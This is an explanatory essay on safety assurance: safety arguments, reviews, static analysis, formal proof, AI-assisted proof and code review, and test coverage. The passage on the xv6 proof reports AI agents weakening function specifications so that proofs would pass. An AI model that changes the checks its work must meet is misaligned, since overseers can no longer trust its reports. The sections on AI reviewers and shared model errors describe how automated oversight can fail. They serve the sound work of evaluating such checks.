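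The simplest protection is a fixed limit on an output, such as a maximum speed for a robot arm. The developer has to show that the output is harmless at the limit in every situation. An arm that moves slowly enough for a worker to step aside can still crush a hand against a table, so it may need a limit on force as well. Limits on single steps need particular care because their effects add up. A controller that may raise a dose by at most 10% at a time can still double it in eight steps.

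### CERN's machine protection argument

The Large Hadron Collider, at the European physics laboratory CERN, sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. A single beam has as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can badly damage the machine. A protection system detects the danger and steers the beams out of the ring into a large block of graphite. In 2022 and 2023, the consultancy Critical Systems Labs and several universities wrote a safety argument for this system in consultation with CERN. The argument concerns damage to equipment, but its structure would work equally well for a hazard to people.

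*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes the result, a diagram with 506 boxes, or nodes. The top claim is that the system protects the collider against damage from beam losses. Four branches cover the system's main parts: about 4,000 monitors that measure stray particles, an interlock that collects warnings, the equipment that removes the beams, and controllers that distribute settings such as the beam energy.

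The beams must be out of the ring within 400 microseconds of a failure. The monitors may take 80 microseconds to report a problem, the interlock up to 120 to process and pass on the signal, and the removal of the beams up to 178. The total is 378 microseconds, which leaves a margin of only 22. The argument must therefore include a claim about each part's speed.

The team used eliminative argumentation, a method in which engineers write down reasons to doubt each claim and try to answer them. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, Millet, Diemert and colleagues give the example of the claim that the interlock passes on a loss of permission to run in less than 100 microseconds. One doubt is that damage to the signal line could block the message. The design addresses this doubt because the line carries a continuous signal while the machine has permission to run, and the beams leave the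 ring when the signal stops. A cut cable therefore shuts the machine down instead of leaving it unprotected.

Resolving other doubts takes more than a design feature. The graphite block could overheat if it absorbed one beam too soon after another. The team answered this by citing the block's heat capacity and a rule that no experiment may start while the block might be too hot. Another doubt concerns beam density. The absorbers can cope with a beam of normal density, but the equipment that removes the beams does not control their density, so the claim that the absorbers can cope needs support from another branch of the argument.

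Nine of the 105 doubts remained as residual risks after the team had finished with the public documents. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the argument. They confirmed all 102 doubts that the team had considered relevant and identified six more that the team had missed or dismissed. The team calculated from this that it had found 94% of the relevant doubts. The true share may be lower, because the experts reviewed an existing list instead of writing their own.

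After the review, ten doubts still had no detailed answer in the public documents. Millet and colleagues describe ten doubts as exposing unmitigated risks, but *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument* (Joyce, Millet and colleagues, 2023) reports that the work revealed no previously unknown vulnerabilities. The gaps seem to have been in the documentation rather than in the machine. The work took 92 working days, a small effort for a system that cost about 200 million dollars.

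Joyce and colleagues contrast this argument with a standards-compliance argument, which they say someone can write with little or no understanding of the design. The contrast is fair, but their own argument also depends on checks. The evidence that a damaged line triggers a shutdown is a document describing the interlock's architecture as CERN's engineers designed it, so somebody still has to confirm that the installed circuits work that way. Critical Systems Labs had audited parts of the system between 2009 and 2012 and helped to verify a critical component mathematically.

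### A dosing model retrained after hazard analysis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In septic shock, its most severe form, intravenous fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, so doctors add drugs called vasopressors to raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40% and notes that doctors still debate the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. Researchers at Imperial College London therefore built the AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends treatment. It learned from records of past patients through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns which actions lead to high scores.

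Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied a model of this kind. They examined the hospital's workflow, asked how a recommendation could harm a patient, and identified sudden changes in the vasopressor dose as a major hazard. Doctors normally change the dose gradually, but a model that considers only the patient's present condition can recommend a low dose and then a very high one at the next step. Jia and colleagues changed the training objective to penalize large jumps and retrained the model. The new model recommended sudden changes less often, and they used this result as evidence in a safety argument.

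The redesign supports only the claim that the hazard is less likely, since it could still occur. A penalty during training discourages jumps, but the model can still recommend one if it expects a large enough benefit. A fixed limit outside the model would rule out jumps above a chosen size, but it could also block a dose that a patient needs in an emergency, as could the infusion pump's limit on typed rates. Retraining also calls for a full set of checks, because it can change the model's other recommendations.

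Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, extended the approach to four clinical hazards and applied it to the AI Clinician itself. On past patients' records, the system recommended fewer hazardous treatments than the doctors had given in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. After the team changed the training objective and retrained the system, it was safer still, with no measured loss of performance. The comparison with doctors is limited because the records may omit a doctor's good reason for giving a risky dose. The records also cannot show how patients would have fared under the system's recommendations.

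Research on such systems continues. A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, lists reinforcement learning as one of three broad approaches to AI support for this treatment, alongside forecasting how much fluid patients will need and estimating how they will respond to it.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. As a result, the nose tended to rise too easily when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS, which responded to a steep angle by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots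 lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS could move the tail by at most 2.5 degrees at a time. But it could act again after the pilots had corrected the movement, so this limit did not restrict the total movement.

MCAS did what its specification required, so testing the code against that specification would not have revealed the danger. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute the crashes to a failure to validate the requirements, since Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a single faulty sensor. They add that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements.

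Three process checks should have caught the problem. A hazard analysis should have examined what MCAS would do if its one sensor read far too high. A simulator trial should have shown whether pilots could cope. Boeing ran trials in which MCAS activated by mistake, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these did not include the false sensor reading. In a real flight, the same reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to deal with everything at once. Finally, Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. After a change that large, it should have repeated both the analysis and the trials with the faulty sensor included.

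Boeing's revised MCAS software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column. If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches itself off because it cannot determine which one is wrong. The safety argument therefore also needs flight tests showing that pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS.

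## Reviews, static analysis and proof: checks that do not run the product

Engineers can find many mistakes, including requirements mistakes like Boeing's, before they have anything to run. Reviews, static analysis and formal proof examine requirements, designs or code directly, but they support claims of very different strength.

| Check | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|
| Review | Competent people compared the work with what it should do, and no mistake they found remains open |
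| Bug-finding tool | The tool recognized no mistake in the code |
| Sound static analyser | No run of the program can have an error of a stated kind, if the analyser's assumptions hold |
| Formal proof | Every run meets a stated specification, if the proof's assumptions hold |

A review is the least rigorous of these checks, but people can review anything written down, including a hazard analysis or the specification that a proof relies on.

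### How a formal inspection works

The classic procedure dates from 1976, when Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described how IBM inspected its software. A team usually has four members: a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. They work in five steps:

1. Overview. The designer explains the design to the team.
2. Preparation. Each member studies the documents alone, together with checklists and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found.
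3. Inspection. One member paraphrases the material aloud and covers every branch of the logic. The team records each error but does not try to solve it.
4. Rework. The designer or coder corrects the errors.
5. Follow-up. The moderator confirms that every error is resolved. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Teams find fewer errors after two hours of inspection, so Fagan limits them to two two-hour sessions a day. At his rate of 150 lines an hour for operating-system code, a team can inspect about 600 lines a day. If a record shows that four people approved 5,000 lines in an hour, they did not inspect the code.

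A safety argument needs the records of the inspection as well as the statement that it took place. Fagan's error list gives the line, type and severity of each error. For example, one entry is for line 47 of a program, which moves the wrong bytes of an eight-byte field into a two-byte field for the year. A summary report names the people and gives the hours they spent on preparation, the meeting, rework and follow-up. Engineers should also record which version the team inspected, because a later edit can invalidate the result. An empty error list could mean that the code is clean or that the inspectors were tired. The hours they spent and the number of errors the same team usually finds help a reader decide between the two.

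A reviewer is independent if they did not produce the work and do not benefit from approving it. Fagan therefore prefers a moderator from an unrelated project and tells managers never to use inspection results to appraise programmers. But even a reviewer from another company can share the author's misunderstanding if they learned about the system from the author's slides. The reviewer can reduce this risk by starting from the hazard analysis and the requirements, and by writing down what the code should do before reading it.

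### How many defects reviews find

Fagan defines error detection efficiency as the errors an inspection finds, divided by all the errors in the product before the inspection. Nobody knows that total, so in practice it is the number of errors eventually found. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit tests found 8 more. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no others, so the inspections' efficiency was 82%. In one IBM systems project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Fagan warns that these results don't represent every situation, and both figures leave out errors that nobody had yet noticed.

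If an inspection finds *n* errors with efficiency *E*, a team should expect *n*(1 − *E*)/*E* errors to remain. For 38 errors and an efficiency of 82%, the estimate is about 8. At 57%, the average for software inspections that *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) cites from earlier research, it is about 29. A team that assumes Aetna's 82% could therefore badly underestimate how many errors it has missed.

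In the 2009 study's own experiment, people who read code with a checklist found about 35% of the defects and people who read it without one found about 43%, which was not a significant difference. Checklists may still help on other material, but a safety argument can't treat the use of a checklist as proof of a thorough review. A more elaborate procedure doesn't guarantee better results either. Porter and Siy conclude from statistical models of inspections that better ways of detecting defects matter more than better process structures.

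Most companies now use a lighter procedure, in which one or two colleagues read each change before it is added to the program, without holding a meeting. Microsoft researchers reported in 2015 that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and concluded that reviews often fail to find serious bugs. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that this figure does not measure the share of defects that reviewers find. If 15 of 100 comments identify defects, the reviewers may have found all 15 defects in the code or 15 out of 150.

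*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so these numbers don't give a detection rate. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect if the change touched many directories or the file had a long history of changes. They were more likely to catch it if the review took longer or if the author and reviewer often reviewed each other's work. The type of defect also mattered, so a team that relies on review needs another check for the types that reviewers tend to miss.

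### What a sound analyser guarantees

A static analyser examines code without running it. Some analysers use abstract interpretation, which replaces each number in the code with a range that is certain to contain it and works out how each instruction changes that range. Suppose the infusion pump accepts weights from 1 to 300 kilograms and multiplies them by 100. The result is between 100 and 30,000, which fits in a variable that can hold numbers up to 32,767. If a programmer later raises the maximum weight to 350 kilograms, the range reaches 35,000 and the analyser warns of an overflow, which a tester would miss if they never tried a weight above 327 kilograms.

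An analyser is sound for a kind of error if it never misses an error of that kind, but soundness leads to false alarms. Suppose the pump splits a 10-millilitre dose between two syringes, with *x* in one and 10 − *x* in the other, and then divides by the sum of the two amounts. The sum is always 10. But an analyser that tracks only the range of each amount, 0 to 10, calculates that the sum is between 0 and 20 and reports a possible division by zero. Engineers have to explain every such warning before they can claim that the error is impossible.

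Bug-finding tools, by contrast, look for suspicious patterns, such as a variable that the program reads before setting it. They leave out doubtful warnings so that programmers keep reading the rest, at the risk of missing real mistakes. They can still find many mistakes with little effort. But when such a tool reports nothing, engineers can claim in the safety argument only that they ran it and dealt with its warnings.

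*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Dassault-Aviation has used sound static analysis on flight control software for its Falcon business jets. The engineers wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred conditions the software relied on, most of which limited the range of a number. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the conditions, and other proof tools handled the rest. Setting up the analysis took about a month of one person's work, and repeating it for each release then saved about a month of manual analysis each time.

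The analyser is a program too and can contain mistakes. Dassault used a platform called Frama-C. Researchers tested it with Csmith, a generator of random C programs, and found fifty bugs (Donaldson, 2026, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*). Donaldson and colleagues also found bugs in commercial tools that chip designers use to approve hardware, including cases where a tool "proved" something false. Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs pose much danger in practice. Still, a safety argument that relies on an analyser should include a confidence argument for it, based, for example, on test results for the tool or its agreement with a second tool built differently.

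### What a formal proof depends on

Range analysis can show that a dose calculation won't overflow, but not that the dose is right. For that, engineers need a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. For the pump's dose routine, it might have two parts:

- Before the routine runs, the weight must be between 1 and 300 kilograms and the prescribed dose between 0 and 5 milligrams per kilogram.
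- Afterwards, the result must equal the weight times the prescribed dose, or the drug's limit if that is lower.

A proof shows that, for every input that satisfies one condition, the code meets a second. A comparatively small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

People who rely on a proof still have to trust the specification, the assumptions and the model of the machine. Suppose another part of the pump's software passes on a weight in pounds. A 70-kilogram patient is then recorded as weighing 154, which is within the permitted range. The proof is still valid, but the calculated dose is 2.2 times what it should be unless the limit stops it. Likewise, a proof that MCAS met its specification would not have made the 737 MAX safer. The model of the machine, which describes what each instruction does, can also be wrong.

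Researchers have tested verified software to see how much these dependencies matter in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions, using random programs generated by a tool called Csmith. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or silently produced wrong code. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of the translation preserves the meaning of the source program. Csmith found wrong-code errors in an unproved part of CompCert, and a mistake in its model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. It found no wrong-code errors in the proved middle part, where the other compilers had many. By early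 2011, about six years of processor time had revealed no wrong-code errors in CompCert's newest version.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. By reading code and running tests, they found 16 bugs, some of which caused servers to crash or return wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications and two were in verification tools. They found no mistakes in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

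Both studies suggest that proofs are very strong evidence for exactly what they cover, and that testers should concentrate on the boundaries of that coverage. For the pump, that means testing how the proved routine gets its inputs and how the rest of the system uses its result.

### What DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-178C is the 2011 edition of the aviation software guideline. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, allows developers to use proof in place of some tests. Moy and Ledinot describe how Airbus replaced unit tests with "unit proof" for parts of the software on the A400M, A380 and A350, at first by special agreement with the authorities. An engineer writes a specification for each small function, a programmer writes the code, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the specification. This took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier.

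Developers who rely on tests also have to measure which parts of the code the tests ran. A proof runs no code, so DO-333 asks for four other things:

- The developer has proved every requirement in question and justified every assumption, such as the range of values from a sensor.
- The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- No output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on.
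- The program contains no code without a requirement behind it. Because automatic tools cannot reliably find all such code, the developer has to look for it by review or another non-formal analysis.

Airbus still tests the complete program for timing and for how it works with the hardware. It also analyses the compiled program, since a proof about source code does not cover mistakes the compiler introduces. No proof can detect every missing requirement. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in software already in service tend to lie in the requirements rather than the code, so proof is strongest on the code, where aviation software has fewer problems.

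### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Until recently, few companies had the resources to prove much of their software correct. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Repairing the proof after a feature was added later took about one person-year of work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to the need to write proofs by hand.

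AI models can now write machine-checked proofs. Donaldson dates this change to the leading models of late 2025. A model may produce a wrong proof, but the checker rejects it, so the mistake only wastes time. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs of more than thirty algorithms, produced with a ten-step method that also includes tests and human review.

The most ambitious example so far is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two MIT researchers used AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of code, or 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because this proof covers the compiled program and the detailed workings of the processor. When the researchers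 changed the code and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. The researchers still had plenty to do, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The proof attempt uncovered 13 bugs. Ten were in the xv6 kernel and one was in a text-search program. The other two were in things the proof relied on, namely the official model of the processor and a tool that translates this model.

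It also showed how a correct proof can mislead. Early in the project, agents sometimes weakened a function's specification to make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put specifications and proofs in separate files, to make clear which files the agents should leave alone. Late in the project, they learned that a theorem about surviving power cuts was worthless, because it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

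Even the final theorem does not remove the need for testing. It states, for instance, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. A computer that never outputs anything would also satisfy this, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds.

Someone judging a safety argument with an AI-written proof can skip the 1.6 million lines and should instead examine the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions. Donaldson likewise considers reviewing and testing specifications more important than ever, but is less optimistic about tools that search for proofs automatically, because AI cannot reduce the number of states a system can be in. Some of these tools are also fragile. Amazon's cloud division reported that small, seemingly unrelated edits could make previously verified code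 fail verification.

### When models write the code and review it

Proof still covers only a small part of the world's software, and companies rely heavily on review for the rest. AI agents can write code much faster than people can read it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which the amount of code added rose by 281% in the first month after adopting an AI agent, although the gain faded after two months. In data from more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each proposed change. At Fagan's rate, an agent that writes 3,000 lines a day would keep five inspection teams, or 20 people, fully occupied.

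A common response is to have a second model review the code. Shen and colleagues tested this with three Claude 5.5 models and 90 changes that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a further check of the labels. The best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. The worst setting accepted 78% of the wrong changes. If about 17% of incoming changes are wrong, as in the larger collection the sample came from, about 9% of those the best setting accepts are still wrong.

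These error rates may be too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the strict test may require something that the original request did not, so the reviewer may have been right to accept some of them. The rates may also understate errors on a company's private code, because the strongest model seemed to remember many of the official corrections, which it won't be able to do for private code.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that chose a reviewer by how helpful its comments seemed could therefore pick one that misses most important defects. These rates are not directly comparable with Fagan's,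 because all 174 defects had already got past the projects' own checks. The models were also older than those Shen and colleagues tested, and mostly saw only the changed lines. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers and not decide alone what enters a program.

In a safety argument, a company can treat a model's approval as one more check with a measured miss rate. It should measure that rate on defects planted in its own code, and also count how many correct changes the model rejects. People can then best use their limited time on the requirements, the specifications and the code with the highest integrity levels.

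### Shared blind spots

If a model writes code and a similar model reviews it, both may overlook the same mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that a reviewer with no specification can only compare the code with itself. If the code converts pounds to kilograms consistently but wrongly, nothing in the code reveals the problem.

A second reviewer catches fewer additional defects when both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of defects. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of defects get past both. If their misses have a correlation *r*, the share is 0.16 + 0.24*r*, which is 22% at a correlation of 0.25. At a correlation of 1 it is 40%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of pairs of models judging the same claims.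 Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it. In one comparison, which read judgements from the models' internal activity, it fell from 0.36 to 0.26.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models share more of their mistakes. An unclear specification can also mislead models from different companies. Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures that their AI-written programs shared to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Rewriting an ambiguous sentence may therefore help more than adding another reviewer.

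For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from the other model being a better reviewer, not from its being different from the model that wrote the material. Song also acknowledges that some of the same-model records are of uncertain quality.

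A different reviewer can even do harm. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems and review each other's solutions without running them. The percentages are the share of problems solved correctly:

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
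| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. The reviewers in this experiment had to return a finished program, whereas Fagan's inspectors reported errors and left the author to fix them. Following Fagan's rule would let the writer, or a test, reject a bad correction. A safety argument needs evidence that this reviewer finds mistakes in this writer's work, not just that the reviewer is a different model.

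### What people can review and prove about a learned component

Reviewers of ordinary aircraft software can trace each line of code to a requirement. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* why reviewers cannot do this for a learned component that detects runways. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all weather and light, so engineers use a large set of images in place of a complete requirement. Also, no single weight in the trained network corresponds to any requirement.

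People can still review the training data, checking whether the labels are right, where the images came from and whether they represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Suppose one million images include only 200 of snowy runways at dusk. A random sample of 500 would have about a 10% chance of including any of those 200, so reviewers would probably learn nothing about their labels. They should draw a separate sample for each important condition.

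Training choices need review as well. If engineers put some images from a landing in the training set and others from the same landing in the test set, the test results will look too good. A reviewer can check that all images from each landing are in the same set. The reviewer can also check which errors the training objective penalizes most, since missing a runway and reporting one that isn't there may carry very different risks.

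The most common mathematical guarantee for the trained network itself is local robustness. Engineers choose an image and a small number ε and try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. One method passes ranges of numbers through the network, much as a static analyser does for code. If the method shows that the score for "runway" minus the score for "no runway" stays between 1.2 and 1.8, the answer cannot change. If the calculated range runs from −0.3 to 2.1, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated range may be wider than the true one or an image within ε may change the answer.

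Such a proof covers only images whose pixels differ from those of the chosen image by at most ε. Fog can change pixels by far more, and the proof can hold even if the network gives the same wrong answer for all the images it covers. Nobody has a formula for "contains a runway", but a requirement about distance and speed is easy to write as one. Engineers can therefore prove more if a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed.

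Vidot and colleagues also describe generalization bounds, which limit how far a model's true error rate is likely to exceed its error rate on the training data. These bounds normally assume that the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the training data, so they provide little information about the error rate at a new airport or with a new camera.

Engineers may soon be able to prove more about the software that runs a language model than about the model's behaviour. Donaldson and colleagues have started a project called Keystone to build such software with machine-checked proofs. The software has an unusually clear specification, because the model's weights and the preceding text mathematically determine what it should compute for the next word. But a complete proof would show only that the software follows the weights correctly, so it would not rule out dangerous behaviour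 caused by the weights themselves.

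## Unit tests and statistical tests: what a pass shows

A test runs the real program on only the inputs somebody chose, while a proof covers every permitted input but only for the properties somebody specified. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, distinguish testing to find faults, so that programmers can remove them, from testing to judge how reliable a program is. To find faults in the infusion pump, a tester tries whatever seems most likely to break it, such as a weight of zero. To estimate how often the pump fails, the tester has to draw inputs at random, in the proportions found in hospitals.

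Confusing the two uses leads to wrong conclusions. If the pump fails on 10 of 500 deliberately awkward inputs, that does not mean it fails 2% of the time in use, because nurses may rarely enter such inputs. And if the pump handles 3,000 typical entries correctly, it may still crash on an unusual weight that was not among them.

### Deriving unit tests from a safety requirement

Suppose the pump's dose routine must never return more than a drug's limit of 400 milligrams. It accepts weights from 1 to 300 kilograms and prescribed doses of up to 5 milligrams per kilogram. The tester looks for the points at which the required behaviour changes, picks cases on both sides of each, and works out the expected results from the requirement:

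| Weight | Prescribed dose | Expected result | Reason for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kg | 5 mg/kg | 350 mg | Ordinary patient, below the limit |
| 80 kg | 5 mg/kg | 400 mg | Exactly at the limit |
| 81 kg | 5 mg/kg | 400 mg, not 405 mg | Just above the limit |
| 300 kg | 5 mg/kg | 400 mg, not 1,500 mg | Heaviest permitted patient |
| 0 kg or 301 kg | 5 mg/kg | Error message, no dose | Outside the permitted range |

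If every case passes, the routine is right for these inputs. Testers can only infer that it is right for the inputs in between, and that inference is weaker than in other kinds of engineering. A bridge that carries 10 tonnes will also carry 9, but a program can work at 80 and 82 kilograms and fail at 81, because a small change in a program's input can cause a large change in its output (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Testers therefore need some reason to think that the code treats the untested inputs like the tested ones, which is why they also look at which parts of the code their tests ran.

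### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of the code, or of the decisions in it, that a set of tests has exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, insist that it is a measure and not a method of testing. Testers write their cases from the requirements, and a tool then reports what those cases missed. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation software guideline, uses three measures:

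- Statement coverage is complete when the tests have run every statement at least once. It applies to the three most critical levels of software that need structural coverage, A to C.
- Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, is complete when every decision has come out both true and false. It applies to levels A and B.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. It applies only to level A, software whose failure could prevent a safe flight and landing.

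A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and" or "or" inside it, according to the definition that *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) takes from DO-178C. Suppose the pump should start if its door is closed (A) and either a nurse presses the start button (B) or a scheduled dose is due (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four of them are enough for MC/DC:

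| Test | A: door closed | B: button pressed | C: dose due | Should the pump start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the door, so they show that the door can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the button, and tests 3 and 4 for the scheduled dose. The strictest form of MC/DC, which *EQ-Robin* (2025) describes, requires a pair like this for every condition, in which all other conditions stay the same.

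Test 1 alone would run the statement that starts the motor. Tests 1 and 2 together give full branch coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had checked only the door and forgotten the button and the schedule. MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so a decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. NASA advises its engineers to rewrite a requirement to avoid combined conditions if they can, and to use MC/DC where testing every combination is impractical.

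Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a dangerous mistake. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still pass, and they give full MC/DC for the wrong code too, but the pump starts with its door open whenever a scheduled dose is due. A tester who began with the safety requirement that the pump must never start with its door open would have tried each way of starting it in that state and found the mistake. Changing test 2 to an open door, no button and a dose due would also reveal it. The new set still has four tests and full MC/DC, so the coverage figure can't show which set is better.

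### Does coverage find faults?

It is often informative to see which code is not run by tests written from the requirements. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) measured coverage on about 6,000 lines of software that controlled which way a scientific satellite pointed. Tests based on the specification had already found several errors, including a threshold a thousand times too high. Coverage tools then showed that most of the code these tests had missed was error-handling code.

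New tests for that code found that it crashed when handling an invalid magnetometer selection. The analysis also exposed an outdated variable. Programmers had changed how the software recorded that the solar paddles were open, but some code still used the old notation, so it would have picked the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The effect was too small to notice in simulations.

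Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson conclude that MC/DC was worth the effort and that weaker measures would not have been enough. Their results are stronger evidence for measuring coverage than for using MC/DC in particular. The one problem they describe as needing MC/DC to find turned out to be harmless, and only 11% of the program's decisions combined several conditions. They acknowledge that one program is not enough to settle the question.

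Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five larger Java programs, drawing 31,000 random sets of tests from the programs' existing tests. They measured how well each set found faults with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, such as reversing a condition, and records how many make a test fail. Sets with higher coverage generally detected more changes, but among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation fell to between low and moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted how well a set detected changes no better than statement coverage did.

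They conclude that coverage is useful for finding neglected code but is a poor target, and that aviation's MC/DC rule may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. The criticism of aviation goes further than their evidence supports, because their random test sets rarely reached very high coverage and were not designed from safety requirements.

Holmes later co-wrote a criticism of this kind of experiment with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, and the number of tests follows from that. Coverage and the number of tests therefore rise together, so holding one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection. Chen and colleagues instead selected existing tests one at a time for 231 real faults, keeping a test only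 if it covered something new. The resulting sets detected more faults than random sets of the same size. Once coverage was complete, adding tests that detected further artificial changes worked best.

A figure such as "95% coverage" adds little to a safety argument on its own. The developer should list the uncovered 5% and explain each gap, since that code may well include the error handling. The developer can also report what share of deliberately planted faults the tests detected.

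Error handling deserves attention in testing. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those 48, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly.

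Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some of that code was empty or contained only a note such as "TODO". The 58% figure describes faults that had escaped the developers' existing tests, and 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures came from one system, so it may not hold for a pump or a car. Still, a pump's testers can easily unplug a sensor or send an impossible reading and check what the software does.

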